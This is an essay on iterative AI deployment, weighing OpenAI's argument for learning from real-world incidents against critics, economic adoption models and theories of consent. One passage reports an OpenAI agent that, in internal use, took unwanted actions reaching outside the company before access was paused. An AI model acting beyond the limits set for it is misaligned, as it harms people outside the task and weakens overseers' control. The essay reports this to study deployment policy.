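# Should the public accept AI risks so that society can learn from incidents?

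## What is the public being asked to accept?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing artificial intelligence (AI) systems in steps and using what goes wrong at one step to make the next one safer. Deployment here means use outside the developer's controlled tests, whether by the company's own staff, selected customers or the public. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has stated this practice as a principle. It reasons that some failures appear only in use, so a company can't find them without releasing the system. This exposes people outside the company to risks that nobody can fully describe to them beforehand.

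Claude Fable 5, which the American developer Anthropic launched in June 2026, is a convenient case because a government intervened openly. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used an export-control power of contested legality to force Anthropic to shut the model down worldwide, according to an account on the website of the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group. The administration eventually accepted the release. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht describes rounds of negotiation in which Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers, the filters meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, and explain their limits.

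A release like this exposes three groups of people to risk. Users chose the model, benefit from it, can read the company's warnings, and can stop using it. Bystanders bear some of the model's risks without having chosen it. They include the staff of a firm whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help, or a tenant whose landlord lets the model answer complaints, and they may never learn that a model was involved. The third group is the citizens of the country whose government allowed the release, because their officials accepted the risk on their behalf. People in other countries don't fit neatly into these groups. The shutdown applied worldwide, so an American decision determined their exposure too, although they have no vote in American elections.

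### The developers' case

The fullest statement of the doctrine is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a web page that drew much comment in March 2025. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, the only useful thing to do with today's weaker systems would be to practice for the jump by treating them with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On that view, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so OpenAI claims that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

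The argument is that theory and laboratory tests cannot foresee every way a system will fail, and that real use reveals failures they miss. The developer can then repair those failures and build tests from them. It concludes that the lessons will also apply to the next system, because that system resembles the current one. The argument depends most on this last step, which OpenAI qualifies by calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

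OpenAI sorts AI failures into misuse by people, misaligned AI (a system that acts against human values or its instructions) and disruption of society. It says their severity could range from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". It also says a future model's risks may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, it would test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things made with the model but not the model itself. The request to the public therefore has a limit, but in this statement OpenAI decides where that limit falls.

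OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the argument again, this time about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The company wrote in July that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", because test conditions never quite match real use and a system that works for hours or days has more chances to do something unwanted. Its evidence was a model that, in limited internal use, took unwanted actions that existing tests had not covered, some of which reached outside the company. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

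By the company's account, that was a complete learning loop, which runs from detecting an incident through reporting, investigation and repair to sharing the lesson with others. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or crossed a limit that people had set for it (laws define the word more narrowly). A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The July episode supports the argument, but only in a narrower form than the 2025 statement gives it. OpenAI learned from its own staff's use of the model, which it monitored and could readily stop. Nothing in the episode suggests that the company had to expose the general public to the model to learn the same things, and OpenAI concluded that it could close the gaps before it widened access.

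The rest of the case is that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. OpenAI argued this in an earlier statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, and said that people with first-hand experience of the tools can join the conversation about them more effectively. It added that everyone affected by the technology should have "a significant say" in its development. The point about experience has some merit, because someone who has caught a chatbot confidently making a mistake has learned something that is hard to convey in written advice. But using a product is very different from having a say in its development, and some people affected by AI may neither use it nor have a say.

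Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that society needs time to build resilience against misuse before an AI capability becomes widely available. In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, she calls the periods between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability "adaptation buffers". OpenAI, by contrast, treats wide access as a good part of how people prepare. Yet the company's own charitable arm appears to accept some of Toner's point, because it would have little reason to fund preparation if using AI were enough. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* reports that the foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants so that society's ability to harness AI can keep up with the technology.

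By September 2026, OpenAI was making the request in a different tone. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress. He asked Congress for mandatory regulation, including clear rules for reporting incidents, and promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. That summer, OpenAI's newsletter *When progress requires pacing* had already reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by feedback, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI still supports iterative deployment, on the condition that safeguards keep ahead of capabilities.

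### What happened with GPT-2

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had few complaints about most of the 2025 statement, but he objected to its account of how OpenAI released GPT-2. Nolan (2025) recounts the episode in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, published in Fortune. GPT-2 was a language model that could write poetry and several coherent paragraphs before its text tended to become nonsense. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full model, citing possible misuse, and let a few news outlets try a demonstration version. Many academic researchers thought the stated danger was overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging release. OpenAI then released a partial version and, months later, the whole model.

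The 2025 statement uses GPT-2 as its example of the old outlook, the excessive caution of people who expected a sudden jump. Brundage, who took part in the discussions at the time, replied that none of the caution was based on that expectation. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each step, which it now calls iterative deployment, and many security experts had thanked it for doing so.

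OpenAI seems to have edited the passage at some point. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quotes a version that calls the caution "disproportionate". OpenAI's page now uses "outsized" instead, and adds the word "initially" to the statement that the company held the model back. If these are edits, they bring the passage slightly closer to Brundage's account, though OpenAI still doesn't concede that his account is right.

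The dispute over a model that nobody would now think dangerous still matters because the two accounts of its release have opposite implications. If the caution of 2019 was a mistake, a developer should want strong evidence of danger before it holds a model back. If it was an early staged release (one that starts with few users or limited functions and widens only if monitoring finds no serious problem), then it worked as intended, and the lack of any disaster afterwards is no argument against it. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them", and that without such evidence it would keep releasing models.

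Brundage has the stronger case on the history. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-2, then released a partial version, then released the full model months later, which is a staged release by any ordinary description. His reading of OpenAI's intentions is harder to establish. In the same statement, the company writes that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", which is hard to reconcile with a rule of releasing models until somebody proves danger. Still, someone who read only the statement's GPT-2 passage would think that caution had been the mistake.

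thezvi also defends the caution, on the ground that the worries look silly only in hindsight: the point of going step by step was to test them while OpenAI could still turn the model off. He supports iterative deployment for present systems, given proper precautions, but only on condition that what a developer learns from it also helps to settle when releases should cease. And he separates open from closed deployment. A developer can afford to be bolder with a closed one, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

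Other critics questioned the assumption that each system resembles the last. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives its author's views and not the institute's, criticizes the word "continuous". Forecasters use it for progress that follows the earlier trend, but such progress can still be too fast for anyone to learn from. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, with the change starting within a few years. This seems to me the most damaging point against the 2025 argument,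 because someone can accept OpenAI's forecast and still argue that the lessons will not arrive in time.

### Knowing too late

AI poses a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it fairly cheaply, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

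Iterative deployment is one way to try to learn about a technology while it is still easy to change. A developer releases a little, fixes the problems that appear, and then releases more. This works only if each step stays reversible. Developers can often withdraw a single model. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within days of launch because it ran the model on computers under its control, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

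An industry is much harder to reverse than a model. OpenAI says some people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as a chance to learn, while others saw it as a setback for safety. In thezvi's view, learning had little to do with the release's main effects, which were to set off a surge of use and spending, bring OpenAI capital and attention, and help turn it into a product company. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was reporting a billion-plus users, more than 2 million business customers and tens of thousands of advertisers, and describing a "flywheel" in which broad access pays for the next models. If OpenAI later learned that it should pull back, many of those people and firms would lose something, and so would OpenAI itself.

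The current form of this problem is the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that governments commissioned from international experts. AI capabilities can change quickly, while evidence about their risks builds up slowly. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared for the harm. Collingridge worried mainly that a technology would become too entrenched to change. With AI, evidence about one model may also arrive after its developer has moved on to another.

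Uncertainty alone does not settle whether to proceed or wait. The MIRI essay compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement, both of which presented open scientific questions as a reason to carry on. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI names grave dangers in the statement the essay criticizes. But the essay is right that waiting is another possible response to uncertainty. A further difficulty is that, by the developers' own argument, some of the evidence that would show whether exposing people to AI risks is acceptable comes from exposing them.

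### Four questions in one

Arguments about whether the public "accepts" AI risks tend to slide between four different questions.

Acceptance means that people in fact put up with the risk, and one can look for it in surveys, in votes, or in the number of people who keep using a product. Lehane worried about losing this acceptance in a May interview, Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026). He was concerned that AI was becoming unpopular and suggested that companies find ways to share the wealth they create, much as Alaska shares oil and gas revenue with its residents. Such payments might well make people more tolerant of AI, and might even make the bargain fairer, but they would not make an unsafe system any safer.

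Acceptability, meaning whether it is right to expose people to the risk, is a separate matter. People can put up with an unacceptable risk because they have never heard of it, or refuse an acceptable one out of fear. Acceptability depends on how bad the harm could be, who bears it, who gains, and whether the developer could have learned the same thing more safely. Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof concerns acceptability, and so does that of the psychologist Gary Marcus, who told Nolan that OpenAI's doctrine was an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it properly in isolation.

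Another question is whether the public has given informed consent, which is voluntary authorisation from someone who has heard what the risks are and understands them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, seems to have been referring to a lack of such consent when he spoke to Nolan of "reckless experimenting on the public". According to the MIRI essay, AI companies are gambling with humanity's survival "without humanity's knowledge or consent". A user who reads a warning and carries on has agreed to something, but a bystander has not. The developers' best argument is that no set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but if that is true, no warning can list every risk for users to consent to.

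The remaining question is who had the right to decide. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others or exposes them to risk, and it is separate from whether the decision is good. A company may judge a risk correctly without having the right to judge it for everyone. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that "societies will have to find ways of democratically deciding" about the trade-offs. Eighteen months and many releases later, Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, still "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks.

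## Is it better to release AI and learn, or to wait?

AI companies argue that some failures appear only in use. Political scientists and philosophers made a more general case for trial and error decades ago, in writing about government, energy and engineering. Since 2023, economists have also modeled the choice between adopting AI quickly and holding back. Their results differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge of harm comes from.

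### The older case for trial and error

The philosopher Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers try a change in a limited part of society and learn from what goes wrong, instead of remaking everything at once. Charles Lindblom, a political scientist and economist, similarly argued that officials cannot gather and process enough information to work out a complete plan, so they do better to "muddle through" in small steps, correcting mistakes as they go. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, draws on both men to propose an alternative to prediction that is essentially iterative deployment for technology in general. He adds that any new technology is in effect an experiment on society, whether or not anyone has arranged to learn from it.

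The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the case more combatively in April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In a letter to *American Scientist*, he defended an earlier article in which he had called "no risk" the highest risk of all. He thought opponents of nuclear power were applying a rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, objected that nobody can give that guarantee for something new, so the rule forbids everything new. He thought it would have ruled out the steam engine.

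His main reason is that safety comes from correcting mistakes over time. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people have seen the early ones fail. If society permits fewer trials, it finds and corrects fewer mistakes. Refusing a new technology also leaves people with the risks of what they already use, so it was more useful to compare the dangers of nuclear power with those of the other energy people could afford.

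Wildavsky also thought that trying to prevent harms leaves society less able to cope with surprises. People can imagine endless harms, and ruling out each one is very expensive. Small firms can't afford it, so large organisations take over and fewer people try different things. When something unforeseen happens anyway, society has less money and fewer approaches to draw on. He called prevention "anticipation" and dealing with harms as they arise "resilience". He wanted society to balance the two by guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the others as they come.

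In a later book, *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky leaned further towards resilience, arguing that it is usually the better strategy, though he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, part of his argument was that richer people are safer because they can buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. By this reasoning, a safety rule that makes a country poorer also kills people, and it should at least save more than it kills.

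This is a good reason to count what people lose when a release is delayed, which those who want AI companies to wait sometimes leave out. But it doesn't show that a given release will make anybody safer. A model that speeds up medical research and one that writes more persuasive advertisements may both add to national income, but they are unlikely to affect health equally. The people who grow richer may also not be the ones who bear the risk.

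Wildavsky's preference for resilience also depended on variety. He wanted many sources of energy so that if one failed, the others would keep working. He wrote that if nuclear power looked likely to dominate the industry, he would want to limit it. AI seems closer to that situation than to the competitive energy market he was defending, because it relies on a few general-purpose models, and one company's models alone serve a billion people. A year before the letter, Wildavsky and Weiner had also accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that people must anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover.

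In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that the law should permit experiments with AI by default, because experience reveals failures that regulators would never have thought to forbid. He would reserve the strictest controls for harms that are, for instance, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he gives autonomous weapons as an example. In other cases, critics would have to prove the danger with a proper cost-benefit analysis.

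That burden of proof is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If we can discover the failures only through experience, critics cannot prove them beforehand, and their lack of proof is weak evidence that the system is safe. A harm also doesn't have to be highly probable to outweigh a benefit. A one-in-five chance is enough if the harm is six times as large as the benefit.

### What tests and forecasts miss

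The general case for trial and error supports releasing AI only if real use reveals things about it that safer methods don't. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, the philosopher Mollen (2025) concludes that it often does for large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots.

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with scores, but Mollen finds several weaknesses in them. Testers write benchmarks for abilities they already know about, so they can miss others. A good score in the laboratory may not carry over to a school or an office, where people use the model in ways the testers never tried. It can also be unclear what a benchmark for a concept like fairness measures, since people disagree about what fairness is. Some effects, such as job losses, are not properties of the model alone, so no test of the model could measure them.

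Forecasting has the opposite problem. Experts can consider effects on a whole society, but societies are too complicated to predict confidently, and vivid scenarios tend to draw attention away from more likely ones. Mollen thinks both methods work less well for language models than for most technologies. The models are too large for anyone to fully understand how they work internally, and a larger model may do things that smaller versions did not. Researchers dispute whether such "emergent" abilities are real jumps or result from how people measure them. The dispute hardly affects Mollen's argument, because either way nobody has a complete list of what a model can do.

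Real use fills some of these gaps. New York City's public schools tried language models for planning lessons, and the US Department of Defense compared five models on finding internal information. Trials like these show how a model performs in its intended setting, whether another would do better there, and what rules the staff need. Longer monitoring can detect effects on society as they emerge. But such lessons may quickly become outdated, as one of Mollen's examples suggests. In a 2023 study with 112 Harvard students, phishing emails (messages meant to trick the reader) worked far better when people wrote them than when AI did. That finding was about the models of 2023, so a firm that still relied on it to train its staff would be taking a risk.

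Most of Mollen's examples are studies with a limited group and a specific question. They support learning outside the laboratory, but they don't show that selling a product to everyone is a good way to learn. A company with hundreds of millions of users can observe a lot, but it may not know who those users are, what else changed in their lives, or what would have happened to them without the product.

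He worries more about who keeps the knowledge. AI research has moved from universities into companies, which choose the questions and may withhold the data for commercial reasons. Outsiders then cannot repeat or check the work, and the public can bear the risk of an experiment without receiving its results. A company is also more likely to study problems that affect its sales than those that affect people who aren't its customers.

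Mollen also doubts that these lessons will improve the models. A manufacturer can redesign a toaster after a fire, but a developer can't fix a language model so simply after one bad outcome. A school or hospital that only pays for access can't change the model; it can only change how it uses the model, or stop using it. This doubt seems too pessimistic about developers. OpenAI used the failures in its July episode to build safeguards, though it could do so because it both made the model and monitored its use. For most organisations that find a fault, the lesson is useful only if they report it to the developer and the developer acts on it.

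### Three economic models

Economists can separate these considerations by specifying who learns what, and when. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the case for going slowly. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

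Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it a little less likely. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then while none has occurred, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8 percent.

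A planner acting for society should switch a sector to the new technology only if the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. That loss depends on μ, λ, the chance of getting stuck, and how much damage the sector would do. The planner therefore starts with the sectors that could do the least damage and adds others as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once a disaster seems unlikely.

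If damages are one to five times a sector's output and there is a 50 percent chance of getting stuck with the new technology, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8 percent. The old technology grows at 2 percent in both cases. Faster growth slows adoption for two reasons. The damage a disaster would do also grows faster. And because future gains are larger, a few years' delay reduces the total only a little, while a disaster could reduce it a lot. This holds only when damages are large. If a sector would do better with the new technology even after a disaster, faster growth speeds up adoption.

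In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too fast because they count only the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, AI-made disinformation might be profitable for a social media platform but terrible for democracy. Sector-specific taxes could correct this if a government knew enough to set them. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

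The 40 years shouldn't be taken as a forecast, and the economists ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution. Their most important assumption is that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But this assumption rules out the main argument for iterative deployment, because it means society can learn without releasing anything. They leave for future work the possibility that early adoption teaches society something.

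Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models that possibility over two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage d, which is larger than b. A planner chooses what share of full adoption to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm equals that share, so full adoption always reveals it and a tenth of full adoption has a 10% chance of revealing it.

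If the planner can withdraw the technology, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where μ is now the probability that AI is harmful and δ discounts the second period. The first two terms are the benefit and the expected damage of the first period. The last is the second-period benefit, which society gets only if AI proves harmless, because otherwise the planner withdraws it. Even when the first period brings an expected loss (b is less than μd), the knowledge can be worth paying for. Gans concludes that learning from use is generally a reason to adopt faster when adoption is reversible.

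In the reversible case, his planner always chooses either full adoption or none. A small release risks a little harm and reveals very little, while a full release risks more harm and shows whether the AI is harmful. This result follows directly from the assumption that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to the number of users.

Gans then assumes, as Acemoglu and Lensman do, that "lab learning" replaces learning from use, and the reason to hurry disappears. If adoption is also irreversible, optimists (those for whom b exceeds μd) should hold back to allow time for lab learning. If learning requires adoption and adoption is irreversible, optimists should still slow down, but pessimists may gain from adopting a little to learn more. So a good part of the disagreement between the two papers is about how much one can learn about AI before people use it, which is a factual question.

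The answer probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials roughly do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response. His example is education, where AI may discourage students by making assessment harder but may also give them new ways to learn, and a short test won't show which effect is larger. By the same reasoning, laboratory tests should be better at showing whether a model can write working attack code than whether pupils who use it for years will learn to write an essay.

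Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles allow a limited test and add the difficulty that developers and the rest of society may disagree about the danger. Their results have changed between versions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the first version, found that neither mandatory testing nor mandatory government approval was enough. If tests were cheap, mandatory testing came close to the best outcome when combined with liability, which makes developers pay for the harm their systems do to others. This held even if the law capped those payments.

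The current version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead recommends that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve wider release or order the system's withdrawal. In the paper's model, this achieves the best outcome for society, while charging developers for harm generally does not. A charge influences developers through what they expect to pay, and those who sincerely believe their system is safe don't expect to pay much. The regulator can't correct for this by setting a higher charge because it can't see what each developer believes, but it can require a trial whatever the developer believes.

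Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their model that developers are more optimistic than society. Critics of AI companies will find that plausible, but the recommendation would be less attractive if the regulator had misjudged the danger instead. The regulator must also be able to refuse a wider release after the trial. Guerreiro and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has said that the only suitable way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Under their rule, society would still learn from the trial, but the regulator would decide whether the developer could ship more widely.

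They also differ from Gans in assuming that the first few users in a trial teach more than later ones, so a trial with a tenth of the users needed for certainty could have, say, a 32 percent chance of producing information instead of 10 percent. They mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a developer limiting access to learn about risks first.

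### A worked example

Whether it is better to release AI or wait depends heavily on what a small trial can reveal, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an AI system in full use yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 0.2 probability that it is harmful, in which case full use also causes harm of 60 per period. For simplicity, benefits in the second period count as much as those in the first.

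If society would learn nothing from releasing the system, it shouldn't release it. The expected result of full use is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2 per period, or −4 over both periods, compared with 0 for not releasing it.

Now suppose that full release reveals any harm by the end of the first period and that the developer can withdraw the system completely. The first period still has an expected value of −2. In the second, the system stays in use only if it is harmless, which has a probability of 0.8, so the expected benefit is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the total is 6. Gans's case for release has merit here because learning turns an expected loss of 4 into an expected gain of 6.

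Next, suppose a pilot with 10 percent of the users would reveal the harm just as reliably. Because a tenth as many people are exposed, the first period is now worth −0.2 instead of −2. The second is still worth 8, so the total is 7.8.

A less reliable pilot is worth much less. If it misses the harm half the time, there is a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 probability that the system is harmful and the pilot finds nothing. In that case, the developer releases the system to everyone, with a result of 10 − 60 = −50. The second period is worth 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 3, and the total is 2.8.

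Finally, suppose the harm continues after withdrawal, perhaps because criminals have copied the system or because it has helped to spread a false belief. Discovering the harm then no longer helps the people it affects. With full release, the second period still has an expected benefit of 8 from the chance that the system is harmless, but now also a 0.2 probability of a further harm of 60. Its expected value is therefore 8 − 12 = −4, and adding the first period's −2 gives a total of −6.

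| First-period choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full release, harm revealed, withdrawal works | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| 10% pilot that always reveals the harm | −0.2 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 10% pilot that misses the harm half the time | −0.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Full release, harm continues after withdrawal | −2 | −4 | −6 |

The example shows that learning can be a reason to prefer a staged release to a full one. A pilot that detects the harm with probability q is worth 10q − 2.2, provided q is high enough that finding no harm would justify full release. On these numbers, the pilot is better than immediate full release if q is above 0.82. If q is lower, full release is better, as long as withdrawal works. Gans's assumption is an extreme case, in which a 10 percent pilot detects the harm only 10 percent of the time. Finding no harm would then not justify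 full release, so the pilot would just lose 0.2.

The same arithmetic applies to waiting. Suppose the developer keeps the system in the laboratory for the first period, where tests catch the harm with probability q. Waiting is then worth 10q − 2, slightly more than a pilot that detects equally well, because nobody outside the laboratory is exposed. The pilot is better only if it is more than two percentage points likelier to catch the harm. Mollen's account of what benchmarks miss suggests that many pilots would exceed this small margin. But a full release, even if it is certain to reveal the harm, is better than waiting only if the laboratory would miss the harm more than a fifth of the time.

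It also matters whether people can tell when a pilot has failed to give an answer. In the 2.8 case, everyone assumes the system is safe if the pilot reveals no problems, and they are wrong in one case out of nine. Suppose instead that the pilot shows whether the system is harmful half the time and otherwise clearly gives no usable result, so the developer doesn't release the system. The total is then −0.2 + 0.5 × 8 = 3.8. Some harmless systems stay unused, but no harmful one goes to everybody. A developer should therefore decide before a pilot what it would have to observe to call the system safe, and not treat a lack of complaints as a good result.

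### What a small trial can miss

The simplest argument for wide release is that small pilots can miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a pilot with 10,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of including anyone harmed, while a release to 10 million would harm around 100 people. It is also easier to connect the injuries to the chatbot when there are 100 cases than when there is one. This is a fair argument for eventually monitoring a large number of users, but a developer can expand the release in steps and stop as soon as a pattern appears.

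Adding users doesn't make slow harms appear any sooner. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by letting the short-run effects of an AI system differ from its long-run ones. A school that ran a pilot for a few weeks would learn little about what its pupils will be able to do without help in three years. A few weeks of full release would also reveal little, while exposing more pupils to the same risk.

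Some harms arise only when most people use a system. An AI-written letter may help one job applicant, but if every applicant sends one, employers may stop reading letters. Gans makes a similar point about social media, where a new algorithm can look innocuous at first and still change behaviour more broadly once it is in use. A developer cannot detect such harms by watching a scattered sample of users, however closely.

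These difficulties can combine in education. Gans treats it as a case where no one can know AI's effects until people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman use it as an example of a change society may be unable to reverse, because schools might not manage to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harm learning. If both are right, a small trial would miss the harm, and withdrawing the system after a large trial wouldn't end the harm.

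Popper's idea of experimenting in a limited part of society offers a partial solution. A pilot can cover every pupil in a few towns for several years, rather than one pupil in ten across a whole country, and use similar towns for comparison. This can reveal slow and collective effects while most children remain outside the pilot. However, it takes so long that the developer will probably have replaced the model by the end.

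## Can people consent to risks that nobody can yet describe?

The organisers of a trial that put an AI tutor into every school in a town could ask parents for permission, as doctors must before they operate and researchers must before they test a drug on someone. With the tutor, it is less clear what the parents would be agreeing to, because the trial is partly meant to find out what years of using it will do to children, which nobody yet knows. It is also unclear who else the organisers should ask, since the trial might affect teachers, younger siblings, and pupils in the next town who compete for the same university places.

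### What consent requires

Medicine has the fullest account of consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets it out. The doctor or researcher must tell the patient or research participant what they intend to do and what could go wrong (disclosure), and the person must understand it (understanding). The person must be capable of making the decision, and must make it free of pressure and manipulation (voluntariness). Finally, the person must give permission for something that would otherwise be wrong (authorisation), rather than merely put up with it.

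People also consent to an act as it is described to them. A patient who agrees to an operation on her left knee has not agreed to one on her right knee, even if the surgeon thinks both need it.

A doctor can get a patient's consent without listing every possible harm. Volunteers in drug trials accept that a drug may have side effects nobody has seen yet, but they know that the risk falls mainly on their own bodies, that somebody is watching for side effects, and that they can stop taking the drug. Van de Poel points out that medical researchers can usually say which effects are possible, even when they can't say how likely they are. The developers of an experimental technology sometimes can't say which effects are possible. A person can reasonably accept the risk of a known harm without knowing its probability, but this is much harder when nobody can say what the harm is or whom it will affect.

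Missing information also undermines a refusal less than it undermines consent. If a patient refuses a safe operation because she has misunderstood the facts, her doctors still may not operate, even though the same misunderstanding would have undermined her consent if she had agreed. If this holds for AI too, a shortage of information favours the people who refuse, which becomes a problem when many people share one risk.

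### Four ways of agreeing

Express consent is the ordinary kind, given in words or by signing something. Some AI users give it in a fairly full sense. Suppose a programmer joins a test of an unfinished agent, reads that it sometimes deletes files, and runs it on a spare computer. She knows roughly what may happen and has limited the damage herself. The parents in the town could sign a form too, but it can only describe harms the organisers have thought of, such as wrong answers. If the tutor turns out to make children less willing to argue with a teacher, the parents won't have agreed to that. A signature also covers only the signer and those she may decide for. The programmer can accept the loss of her own files, but not on behalf of colleagues whose shared folder the agent can also reach.

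Collecting signatures is slow, so people often infer consent from what someone does, which is called tacit consent. John Locke thought that even by travelling on a country's roads, a person tacitly agreed to obey its laws while there. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant with no foreign language and no savings does not really choose to stay in his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, and whose staying aboard therefore does not show that he accepts the captain's authority.

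Hume argued that staying shows agreement only if leaving is a real option. Someone who tries a chatbot out of curiosity can leave by closing the window, but an employee whose firm has moved its work onto an AI system would find it harder to leave. Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that companies are already building generative AI into the base layers of applications that people would struggle to avoid. Bystanders are in a worse position than Hume's passenger, who can at least see that he is on a ship. If a fraudster uses a model to empty a woman's bank account, she has done nothing that could count as agreement.

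Accepting terms of service looks like express consent because the user clicks a button, but it is closer to tacit consent because so few people read the terms. The difference became a public issue after Facebook altered what some users saw in order to study their emotions. Critics questioned whether accepting the company's terms amounted to informed consent to an experiment, according to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*. Facebook's researchers had also studied self-censorship by tracking what people typed into a comment box and then didn't send. Probably few users expected this when they accepted the terms.

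Clicking to accept a company's terms may still count as consent to some risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a view on which consent depends on whether a person had a proper opportunity to choose, and someone who ignores a short, clear explanation is responsible for not knowing what it said. That seems right for a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes. But even a careful reader could not have learned from the terms about a risk that the company didn't know about when it wrote them.

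Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked under suitable conditions. Unlike a signature or a click, it can cover bystanders, which probably explains much of its appeal. A defender of iterative deployment could say that any sensible person, including one who has never used a chatbot, would accept some exposure to AI's failures in return for safer systems later.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning in *The Original Position* (1973). He was writing about John Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on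 the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

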